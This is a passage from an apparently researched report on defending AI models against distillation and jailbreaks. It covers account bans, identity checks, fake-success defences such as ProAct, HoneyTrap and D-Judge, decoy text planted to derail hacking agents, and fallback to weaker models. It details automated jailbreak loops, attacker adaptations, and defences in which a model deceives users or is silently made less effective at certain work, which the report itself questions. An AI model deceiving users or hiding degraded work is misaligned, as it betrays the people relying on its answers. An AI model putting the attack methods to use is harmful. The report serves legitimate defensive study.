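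Attackers replace accounts that are banned one at a time, so Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network of accounts to an organisation and act against all of it at once. This too has had mixed results. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. In another case, Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that resold access to life-science researchers, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind it. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

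The volume of reported distillation also grew after February. Anthropic attributes over nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba in three months as it had attributed to the first three companies together. These figures give no sign that bans had made large campaigns impractical. They don't prove that the bans were useless, because nobody knows how large the campaigns would have been without them, and better detection would itself raise the count. In remarks that Adevărul relays from CNBC, Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that stopping the problem completely was very hard but slowing it was worthwhile.

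### What batch-level monitoring cannot see

Monitoring across accounts works only on traffic that the operator can see and is allowed to keep. The platform for life-science researchers had sent its requests through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store what customers send. Many honest businesses want this for confidentiality. The operator can then compare payment and timing, but not the content of past requests.

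Some distillers also avoid sending queries of their own. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. No limit on those users' accounts would have helped, because they were using Claude for their own purposes, sent no more queries than usual and made no suspicious requests. Tom's Hardware, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, likewise describes purchased conversations from legitimate accounts as an obstacle to stopping distillation completely.

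According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect customers' conversations for training. To find the network and close it, an operator would look for signs of resale rather than unusual requests.

### Sharing indicators between companies

An attacker banned by one company can turn to another. The US agencies describe automated failover, in which a distiller's software switches to a different route to the models as soon as the current one stops working. They recommend that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, since a campaign spread across several services may look small on each.

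Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. An indicator might be an internet address, payment pattern or request format seen in an earlier attack. Indicators from one case can help with others because different customers use the same proxy networks. For example, Anthropic found accounts in Alibaba's second pool that also seemed to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

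When one model has stronger safeguards than others, attackers can move to the less protected ones. Zhipu's campaign set out to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, which has stronger safeguards in that field. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because its employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

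Sharing flags between companies can also harm honest users. If one company wrongly flags a shared office address and passes the flag on, the people there may lose access to several services at once, and an appeal to one company may not correct the others' records.

Just Security's article argues that all such private defences are inadequate because they leave distillers with much to gain and almost nothing to lose. It calls for the US government to impose export restrictions and then financial sanctions, including on operators of proxy services. Attackers could not escape these penalties by opening new accounts. The penalties are best suited to companies with offices, suppliers and foreign business to protect, and would hardly affect an anonymous individual looking for a jailbreak.

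### Identity checks and borrowed identities

Verification limits the supply of accounts more directly. After the first campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. By September it could also require proof of identity when an account showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans the account if the user doesn't provide it.

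Checking identity only when an account looks suspicious spares most customers the trouble, but it relies on a detector to flag the right accounts. An account that sends six ordinary requests a day through a residential proxy may never be flagged. Checking everyone would include that account, but it would also turn away customers who dislike handing over documents.

Neither kind of check can establish who uses an account afterwards. In August 2026 Anthropic warned some customers that criminals had used malware to copy their login sessions, the stored data that keeps a browser signed in. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Malwarebytes, 2026) explains that the thieves did not need a password or a second login code. They then used up the owners' allowances. *Anthropic Refunds Claude Users After Stolen Sessions Drain Usage* (Subscription Insider, 2026) describes allowances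 that reset and ran out again without the subscriber doing anything.

Identity checks make accounts more valuable to thieves, since a stolen account comes with its owner's good standing. They also make a mistaken ban more serious, because a person whose verified identity is on a ban list cannot easily open another account. Anthropic did not treat the affected customers as the attackers, though an automatic rule that counted only flags could have. It signed them out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges.

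### The honest users whom limits hurt

Rate limits and budgets restrict heavy users most. A programmer whose coding assistant sends several hundred requests in an afternoon resembles Alibaba's average account more closely than Xiaomi's average account does. Businesses that process documents in bulk and researchers who test models have the same problem.

Bans after a fixed number of flags also hurt honest heavy users, even if the detector is no more likely to flag any one of their queries than anyone else's. Anthropic's two-stage classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic in the trial that Cunningham and colleagues described. If it falsely flagged each honest query independently at that rate, someone who sent 20 queries a day would take about 1,000 days to collect ten flags, and someone who sent 2,000 a day would take about ten days. An office of 100 people who each sent 20 a day would also take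 about ten days if the operator counted flags by payment card.

The operator could let old flags expire, or ban accounts by the share of their queries that get flagged. With a threshold of 1%, neither the heavy user nor the office would be banned. But the attacker in the worked example could then dilute 330,000 flagged queries with harmless ones. That would take 33 million queries in total and cost $16,500 at a twentieth of a cent each, half the price of 33,000 accounts. A rate limit is more useful alongside this rule than by itself. At 1,000 queries a day per account, the diluted attack would occupy 330 accounts for 100 days, giving the operator that long to notice that the accounts belonged together.

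Identity checks also exclude people who cannot prove who they are, or cannot do so safely. Some have no valid documents, as a refugee may have lost theirs, and others have documents that an automated checker doesn't recognise. A dissident may have good reason not to give a foreign company a name and address. Residents of an unsupported country cannot pass honestly, because proving where they live confirms that they aren't allowed to use the service.

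An operator can soften this by letting anyone send a few queries without proving who they are, and asking for identity only from those who want more queries or access to the most dangerous capabilities. That helps the refugee with an occasional question, but it would also help a distiller, since an allowance of 20 queries a day would have been enough for Xiaomi's average account.

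## Misleading answers to suspected attackers

Limits and bans increase the effort each attempt takes, while misdirection makes the answers to flagged queries unreliable without showing the attacker that the system has stopped helping. For example, an image classifier can return the second most likely label, and a language model can write a reply that appears to give forbidden help but contains none.

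Honeypots also deceive attackers. For example, reworr r and Dmitrii Volkov, working with Palisade Research, set up "bait" servers to detect hacking agents built on language models. Honest users seldom come across honeypots, but some customers will receive the false answers used in misdirection.

### Why a false success can end an attack

Many attacks on language models are automated. One model writes a prompt, the target replies, and another model, the judge, scores how far the reply fulfils the forbidden request. The attacking model uses the score to revise the prompt, and the loop ends when the judge gives the top score or the budget runs out. A harmless reply that gets the top score therefore ends the attack without producing the forbidden content, while one that gets a lower but still inflated score leads the attacking model to build on a prompt that was not working.

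Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, state the aim as a formula. Let S_j(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge counts reply r as a success, and S_g(r) be 1 if the reply is really harmful. For attack prompts p, the operator wants a system T that makes the average of

S_j(T(p)) × (1 − S_g(T(p)))

as large as possible. The product is 1 only when the judge accepts a harmless reply. A refusal is harmless too, but it scores 0 because the judge recognises it and the attack continues.

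Zhao and colleagues argue that refusals help attackers by showing which wordings fail. They ran PAIR, an automated attack that rewords its requests after failed attempts, against a filter that refused suspicious requests. Of the successful attacks, 12% succeeded at the first step, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. This is weak evidence, because repeated tries would raise the total even if the attacker learned nothing, and a count that excludes failed attacks has to end at 100%.

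### ProAct

Zhao and colleagues built a defence called ProAct, which replaces refusals with fake successes:

1. Detect. A language model reads the target's reply and decides whether it is a refusal. If so, it passes on a brief description of the topic.
2. Write. Another model, the defender, writes a harmless reply that looks like compliance. Often this is a string of emoji or coded characters, with a claim that the string contains the instructions. The defender sees the description of the topic but not the attacker's prompt, which makes it less likely to write something harmful.
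3. Check. A model acting as the attacker's judge decides whether the fake is convincing. If not, it explains why and the defender tries again.
4. Return. The user receives the first convincing fake, or the last attempt if the defender runs out of tries.

ProAct treats the target's refusal as the sign of harmful intent, although an operator can also trigger ProAct with a separate filter.

The tests covered six models and four automated attacks. PAIR, TAP and DAGR look for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming plans a whole conversation. The forbidden requests came from four standard collections (HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench), with 50 or 100 from each. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four collections, without ProAct and then with it.

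| Target model | PAIR | TAP | DAGR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 1% | 81% → 6% | 94% → 31% | 98% → 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 78% → 11% | 88% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65% → 2% | 81% → 14% | 92% → 41% | 98% → 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% → 0% | 26% → 0% | 91% → 4% | 87% → 10% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46% → 1% | 60% → 4% | 87% → 35% | 91% → 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 28% → 4% | 47% → 27% |

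Zhao and colleagues report a reduction of up to 94 percentage points, achieved with TAP on one model and one collection. The average over all 96 combinations is about 43 points. ProAct nearly eliminated PAIR, but X-Teaming still succeeded on about three in five requests against the Qwen and Llama models. A likely reason is that ProAct does nothing unless the model refuses, and an attack spread over a conversation can avoid provoking a refusal.

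Adding an output filter, which screens the target's replies, helped against X-Teaming. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming's success rate was 8% to 26% with the filter alone, depending on the collection, and 0% to 2% with both the filter and ProAct. DAGR still succeeded on 30% to 41% of requests against the same combination.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on honest users with IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B did not change. But IFEval consists of ordinary requests that a model has little reason to refuse, so ProAct rarely has a refusal to replace. The tests did not include the users at risk, those whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses and who would now get a fake answer instead.

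The attacks were also easier to deceive because the attackers' judge and ProAct's own checker both ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so ProAct tested its fakes against the same model it had to fool. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5, rate 100 of the fakes for compliance on a scale of 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.52, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 was therefore almost as easy to fool, but the researchers had not told it that a reply might be fake, and they did not rerun the attacks with it as the judge.

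### HoneyTrap

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the attacker busy, whereas ProAct is designed to end an attack early. It uses four language-model agents. One delays suspicious conversations and gives vague replies, and another writes replies that suggest the attacker is close to success. A third records the attacker's behaviour, and the fourth uses this record to adjust how strongly the others respond.

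The test used 100 hostile conversations of 3 to 10 turns, each beginning innocently and ending in a forbidden request. With the defence in place, the average attack success rates were 6.4% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.7% on GPT-4, 14.0% on Llama 3.1 and 9.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the best competing defence on each model, the rates were between 11.4% and 26.4%. All four models are old, and there is no result for a current one.

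The evidence that HoneyTrap misled anyone is much weaker. Li, Lin and colleagues counted an attacker as misled if a judging model gave at least one reply in the conversation a harmfulness score of exactly 2 out of 5. By that measure, HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53% to 67% of conversations, about twice the rate of the best alternative. But the researchers had written the attackers' messages in advance, so the test could not show whether a real attacker would believe the replies or give up. For the same reason, the extra text that the scripted attackers used does not show that a real attacker would keep going.

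The paper also reports success rates of 2% to 17% against what it calls adaptive single-turn attacks. These were carefully worded prompts, not attacks by someone who knew how HoneyTrap works.

On 100 harmless conversations, the protected models averaged helpfulness scores of 7.1 to 8.4. Li, Lin and colleagues describe this as comparable to normal performance, though their main results do not give scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. The agents also delay honest users, adding 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to an interaction, and reduce the number of requests the system can process by about a fifth.

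### D-Judge

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mislead the attacker's judge without changing what an answer means. A small language model rewrites each answer to look more harmful. A check called the semantic gate then tests whether the two versions imply each other. If they do not, the system tries again, up to five times.

One example is a question about illegal downloading. The original answer named some methods people use and described the penalties. The rewrite turned the same facts into instructions to use those methods and accept the penalties. The estimated probability that the answer was unsafe, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, rose from 47% to over 99.9%, and a judge's score rose from 3 to 4 out of 5.

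To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues generated milder and more alarming versions of about 18,000 answers and kept those with the same meaning. They first trained it to turn the milder versions into the more alarming ones, then to prefer whichever of two equivalent versions Llama Guard rated less safe. Because the defender cannot know which judge an attacker uses, these comparisons teach the rewriter which wordings look worse without tying it to one judge's scoring scale.

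On GPT-4o, D-Judge cut the average success rate of five conversational attacks from 58.3% to 8.6% over 159 forbidden requests. The best ordinary filter reduced it to 40.4%. ProAct reduced it to 42.4%, a worse result than in its own paper. It hardly affected Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, which succeeded 72.9% of the time with ProAct and 81.8% with no defence.

Gong and colleagues judged each attack's success by the model's original answer when the attack ended. A low success rate therefore means that attacks stopped too soon or went in the wrong direction. If an attack does elicit harmful content, D-Judge still passes it on, because D-Judge preserves the answer's meaning.

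D-Judge also worked well alongside hardening. On Llama-3-8B, the same attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time with no defence. Hardening the model reduced this to 17.0%, D-Judge alone to 10.7%, and the two together to 3.0%.

Unlike the other two papers, this one tests attackers who make some effort to cope with the defence. All the tests used X-Teaming:

| Attacker's adjustment | Success without D-Judge | Success with D-Judge |
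|---|---|---|
| Warn the judge that answers may be rewritten | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Continue after the judge reports full success | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| Use GPT-4o as judge, with a stricter scale | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Use Gemini 3 Flash as judge, with that scale | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| Use GPT-5.4 as judge, with that scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Warning the judge did little to help the attacker. Refusing to stop and using a better judge helped much more, and with GPT-5.4 as judge the attack kept over half of its original success rate. Gong and colleagues did not combine these adjustments, though a determined attacker presumably would.

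They also trained a rewriter that makes answers look less harmful. X-Teaming succeeded against it 34.8% of the time and needed an average of 10.4 revisions instead of 7.6. Alternating between the two directions might make the scores even less useful, but this is only a suggestion in the paper.

D-Judge rewrites everyone's answers, so it is not strictly an active defence. It would become one if the operator used it only in flagged conversations, which would also spare most honest users its side effects. On MT-Bench, where a judging model rates answers out of 10, GPT-4's average fell from 8.99 to 8.34. Some of that fall may come from D-Judge's effect on judges, since GPT-4's IFEval scores barely changed. A bigger concern is that the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and cautious wording and to endorse whatever harmful goal the user has. In a human review of 100 sampled rewrites, about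 one in ten of those that passed the semantic gate had not kept the same usable information.

### Answers that teach a copy less

Someone who distils a model also depends on its answers, but trains another model on them instead of judging them. An operator facing distillation campaigns like those Anthropic reported could return answers that are useful to read but make poor training data.

An early method protected image classifiers that return a probability for every label. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz altered these probabilities, within a fixed limit, so that a model trained on them would adjust its parameters in the wrong direction. If the top label stays the same, the alteration doesn't affect customers who need only that label, or an attacker who trains a copy on that label alone.

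Savani, Trockman and colleagues developed a method for text in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The method changes those probabilities in three steps:

1. The operator takes a stand-in for the distiller's model, with parameters θ, and finds the direction g in which a small change to θ would most increase its errors on some task, such as mathematics.
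2. For each possible next token, the operator calculates Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε, where ε is a small number. Δ is high if the token becomes more likely when the stand-in gets worse at the task.
3. The protected model draws its next token with probability proportional to exp(log q(token)/τ + λΔ). Here q is the protected model's own probability, τ controls how varied its answers are, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

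Training on a token makes that token more likely. If a worse version of the stand-in would also assign the token a higher probability, training on it tends to make a student model worse. On mathematics problems, student models learned considerably less from text produced this way than from ordinary text by a teacher of similar accuracy.

A larger λ damages the student more but also makes the protected model's own answers worse. The operator could limit the worse answers to suspected accounts by setting λ to zero for everyone else, which would make the method an active defence. A distiller could check for this defence by training a small model on a sample of the answers before paying for the rest. This would take longer than reading one answer, but it is a normal precaution before an expensive training run.

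### Decoys for automated intruders

Misdirection can also protect a computer network against an intruder that is itself an AI agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced a system called Mantis, which sets up decoys and plants instructions in them to mislead such agents as they work. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, extended the approach to 15 techniques. The defender plants short pieces of text where an agent will read them but an employee probably will not, such as comments in a web page's code, unused settings and fake log entries. The text can serve three purposes:

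- A cloak hides something valuable, for example by giving a false version number for a piece of software.
- Honey exposes the intruder, for example with a fake password that nobody has an honest reason to use.
- A trap delays or stops the intruder by sending it in circles, offering too many leads or prompting the underlying model to refuse further work.

Some of the traps go as far as hacking back, by getting the agent to run the defender's code on the intruder's own machine.

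Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted 249 texts in 17 kinds of places and tested them on three hacking agents, each running on four models. On average, the texts worked 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. Misleading information worked better than explicit commands to ignore previous instructions, which usually made the texts less effective because the models recognised the manipulation.

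The full test used 11 machines built for hacking exercises. PentestGPT, an agent running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without decoys and three times with ten decoy texts planted. It got into the machine in 14 of 33 attempts without decoys and in none of the 33 with them. The paper describes this as protecting 11 machines with 100% success, but the agent never got into four of them even without decoys, so the evidence comes from the other seven.

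The agent in this test knew nothing about the decoys, and the researchers assumed that nobody would step in when it got stuck. A person watching its progress might have noticed the loop and redirected it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also considered agents that know about the defence, including one trained on 2,000 examples with and without planted text. They made its test examples by rewording the training examples, so the test only measures how well it recognises familiar decoys, and an intruder on a real network may meet new ones. The models in all these tests date from 2024, and newer agents may be less easily distracted.

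The same trick can reveal that someone has hijacked an operator's own AI agent, for example through hidden instructions in a web page or email the agent reads. Rassul and Rashid (2026) put fake tools and fake credentials among the agent's real ones. A properly working agent has no reason to use the fakes, so any use of them is strong evidence of a hijacking. They are closer to a honeypot than to a misleading answer.

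### Attackers who can check

An attacker who recognises a fake answer is in much the same position as one who gets a refusal, because both lack a real answer and know that the system flagged the request. Misleading answers therefore have the greatest advantage over refusals when they take a lot of work to check.

Attackers can easily check many kinds of answer. They can run a requested program on an isolated machine. They can look up a fact, or include questions whose answers they already know to test whether the system's answers are still accurate. ProAct's coded strings are among the easiest fakes to expose, because anyone who tries to decode one will find no instructions in it.

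Instructions for making a dangerous substance are much harder to check than programs. The attacker needs equipment, materials and skill, and a failed attempt does not show whether the instructions were false or the attacker made a mistake. Suppose an attacker has 20 convincing answers, one of which is real. The attacker would have to test ten or eleven on average to find it, which would take about ten minutes for programs at a minute each, but about 21 weeks for laboratory procedures at two weeks each.

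Misleading answers create extra work even for attackers who know about the defence. A refusal doesn't make the answers that do get through less useful, but an attacker who knows that some apparent successes are fake has to check every real one too. The attacker may still find easier partial checks, such as comparing an answer with published research or asking another model to look for mistakes.

An attacker could also compare answers across accounts. If a flagged account and a new account get quite different answers, at least one answer may be fake. Language models often vary their answers, so small differences prove little, but a real procedure and an invented one are likely to differ in substance. This comparison would reveal nothing about D-Judge in its tested form, because every account gets rewritten answers.

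The experiments cover only some of these possibilities:

| Experiment | Did the attacker know of the defence? | Did the attacker use a stronger judge? | Did the attacker compare accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAct | No | No, though GPT-5 scored 100 fakes separately | No |
| HoneyTrap | No | No, the attacks were written in advance | No |
| D-Judge | In one test, the judge was warned | Yes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash | No |
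| *Cloak, Honey, Trap* | Not on the 11 machines, but in separate tests | Does not apply | Does not apply |

None of the three language-model defences was tested against an attacker who tried to use the answers. The benchmarks measure whether a judge accepts a reply, but misleading replies are designed to corrupt that judgement. A better test would give people a task with a result they can check, tell them that some answers may be fake, and measure how much longer they take.

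Misdirection also does nothing about a prompt perfected elsewhere. Gong and colleagues accept that D-Judge is unlikely to stop attackers who prepare prompts on other models, because they do not need feedback from the defended system. ProAct has the same weakness if the target answers the finished prompt without refusing.

### Fakes that cause harm

A convincing fake may contain real harmful information. ProAct instructs its checker to accept a reply only if it contains specific, harmful details that address the request. When the checker rejects a fake, the defender uses its reasons to make the next version more convincing. Zhao and colleagues' formula requires the fake to be harmless, but no step in ProAct checks this, so the system relies on the defender following its instructions.

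Keeping the attacker's prompt from the defender reduces this risk, because a model that knows only the general topic is less likely to answer the exact question. Meaningless code reduces it further, since it contains nothing to leak. An operator could also have experts write and review a set of fakes in advance. But attackers who share the answers they receive would soon recognise a fixed set, and a fake that experts know to be ineffective may still be dangerous. Someone who follows a false chemical procedure could cause an explosion or release a toxic gas without making the substance they wanted.

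Misleading answers can also endanger honest users. Suppose a child has swallowed some cleaning product, a parent asks how much of it is poisonous, and the system mistakes this for a request about poisoning someone. If the system refused, the parent would look for help elsewhere. A vague reply like HoneyTrap's, which seems to be leading up to an answer, could keep the parent waiting. A false figure could persuade them that the child is safe.

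Such mistakes could easily outnumber the times attackers are deceived. In the hypothetical service with 10 million queries a day, an operator who gave a false answer to every flagged query would do so for about 10,000 honest queries a day, while deceiving attackers 95 times.

The operator could use misdirection only after several flags, or only on subjects where few honest people need detailed instructions. That would protect the parent if medicines and household products were excluded, but not a toxicologist or a security researcher, whose ordinary work looks suspicious and who may rely on the details. The operator could exempt such people once they verified who they are, but this would help only those who knew to ask. Whether or not the operator must tell users that the service sometimes deceives them, those who find out may reasonably doubt its correct answers too.

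Another option is to make fake answers useless instead of false. A parent who receives a string of emoji will be confused, but will not mistake it for a safe dose. But an attacker will not be fooled for long either. The plausibility that makes a false procedure harder for an attacker to detect also makes an honest reader more likely to trust it.

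## Answering suspected users with a weaker model

A parent who asks how much of a cleaning product is poisonous needs a correct answer, and most recent language models can give one. With fallback, a system that wrongly flags the parent as a poisoner passes the question to a less capable model, which can still give useful but more limited help.

Fallback lies between refusing suspected users, which gives them no help, and misleading them with an answer that is worthless by design. A fallback answer is genuine, and for many requests it is as good as the stronger model's would have been. Anthropic made this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, calling fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

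The effect of fallback depends largely on whether the operator tells the user that a weaker model answered. If the operator does, fallback works like a partial refusal, because the user knows that the stronger model did not answer. Otherwise, the user assumes the answer is the best the stronger model can produce, which is closer to misdirection.

### When a weaker answer limits harm

Fallback limits harm only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill. Suppose the stronger model succeeds at a harmful task with probability s and the weaker one with probability w, and the detector catches a share c of the attacker's requests. Fallback changes the attacker's chance of success from s to

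(1 − c) × s + c × w

which is a drop of c × (s − w). If the two models are almost equally good at the task, the drop is small even with a perfect detector.

Refusal is safer than answering with a weaker model only when the attacker has no other way to get the weaker model's help. In that case, refusal removes the term c × w. But companies usually offer their weaker models to everyone, so a refused attacker can send the same request to one directly.

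The gap between two models can vary widely within one field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the company's new programming model with the previous one, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two did equally well on professional-level hacking puzzles. When asked to find and exploit flaws in web applications, the new model succeeded 90% of the time and the older one 87%. The gap was much larger in exercises that required a complete attack on a simulated network, for which OwnYourAI gives pass rates of 80% and 53%. If an attacker succeeded at these rates and the detector caught 95% of requests, falling back to the older model would reduce success by about 26 percentage points on the network exercises, 3 on the web applications and none on the puzzles.

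Fallback also doesn't protect against requests the detector fails to flag. An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts, as in the tests by Brown and colleagues, can get the stronger model's help with each part.

### OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious cyber requests

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out.

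OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, but most security requests are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer fixing the code or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious activity. The system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a general model with weaker cyber skills, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's rules for its programming tool Codex.

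The checks initially applied to accounts as well as requests. A programmer whose account had triggered them could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for ordinary work, and had to join the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to get it back. Individuals joined by verifying their identity, and businesses could apply for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI planned to switch later to checking individual requests in most cases, because it recognised that identity checks would not suit everyone.

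OpenAI began rerouting users before it started notifying them. On 12 February a subscriber posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026), a forum discussion, showing that GPT-5.2 had answered in place of the newer model. The subscriber had checked the log only because Codex had become slower and felt different. In a message copied into the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it still planned to add notices throughout Codex. It introduced them first in a test version of its command-line tool, and invited users to report rerouting they thought was wrong.

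Some of the early flags were errors. Forum users reported that a fault had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag people for cyber abuse, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. These reports are weak evidence of how many people were affected, but they illustrate why it matters to notify users. The subscriber who read the log could complain about the flag, but a user who thought the model was only performing badly that day would not have known there was one.

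OpenAI has since retired both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the title of a forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, so the original pairing no longer applies to those subscribers. The published Codex rules still describe the pairing, the notices, how to get verified and how to report a false positive.

Under the rules for the API, which other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models, OpenAI refuses requests and suspends access instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers two newer models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI temporarily withdraws access and requests return an error. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask for access back before a seven-day period ends.

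The suspension may cover a single user or a whole organisation. Suppose a company runs a programming assistant with 1,000 users, and one of them sets off the checks. If the company labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off that user alone, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, all 1,000 may lose access. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers whose data it does not retain, sometimes halfway through an answer.

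Verified security workers can still apply for access, but each approval now covers only a particular person or service, for a particular project, model and product. Verifying an identity is not enough to get the specialist models.

### Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that it has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model available only to vetted partners, but with added safeguards. According to the launch announcement, classifiers would screen requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8.

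In Anthropic's apps the switch was automatic, and users saw a notice naming the model that had answered. Software using the API got a refusal and a reason unless its developer had turned fallback on. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if a classifier flags a partly written answer and fallback is on, the system keeps the text and Opus 4.8 continues from that point. Later turns in the conversation can then go straight to Opus 4.8.

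In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 once its classifiers were active. By the formula above, fallback therefore helped considerably, provided attackers could not get past the classifiers. Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

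Newer models have changed which fallback makes sense. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out separate arrangements for each subject:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier language-model development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, after the change of June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
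| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |

"Dual-use" work has both beneficial and harmful uses. Opus 5 can take over biology questions from Opus 5.5 because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable of the long research tasks that create the greatest risk. It cannot take over offensive cybersecurity work, for which its own flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. The weaker model has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

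A user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Someone who uploads a long report and asks for a summary may get a weaker model because of one page on viruses. The user can switch back, but the same text may set off the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged conversation pauses and they choose what to do.

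Anthropic now also charges for some blocked requests. In June it charged nothing if Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request before any answer appeared. By September it was charging for such blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5 if the request concerned biology, distillation or language-model development. It did this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and chose these subjects because its false positive rates were lowest there. The charge makes each flag slightly more expensive for an attacker, but honest users flagged by mistake pay it too.

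### The wide biology classifier and the August change

In the launch announcement that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, which means that fewer than one in 20 did. Anthropic's earlier two-stage system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges, but a session can contain many exchanges, and Fable 5's classifiers covered much more.

The breadth was deliberate, especially in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Legitimate research can closely resemble weapons work. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By sending blocked queries to a weaker model, Anthropic could release Fable 5 for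 other subjects at once, but nearly everyone with a biology question would get a weaker answer.

Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August. The company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. After the change, flagged requests went to Opus 5.

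Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should therefore trigger far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations more permissive access to its models.

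The 85% figure covers all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistaken. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks on some set of traffic, the new one would cause about 150, but the figure does not show how many of those 150 users were honest. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate. The improvement for ordinary users is probably large, but we don't know how many more attacks the new classifier misses.

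### The hidden limits of June 2026

Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard, which the launch announcement did not mention. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own.

According to the original wording of the system card, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at such work, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". This safeguard did not switch models; the possible methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations and giving it a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than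 0.1% of organisations.

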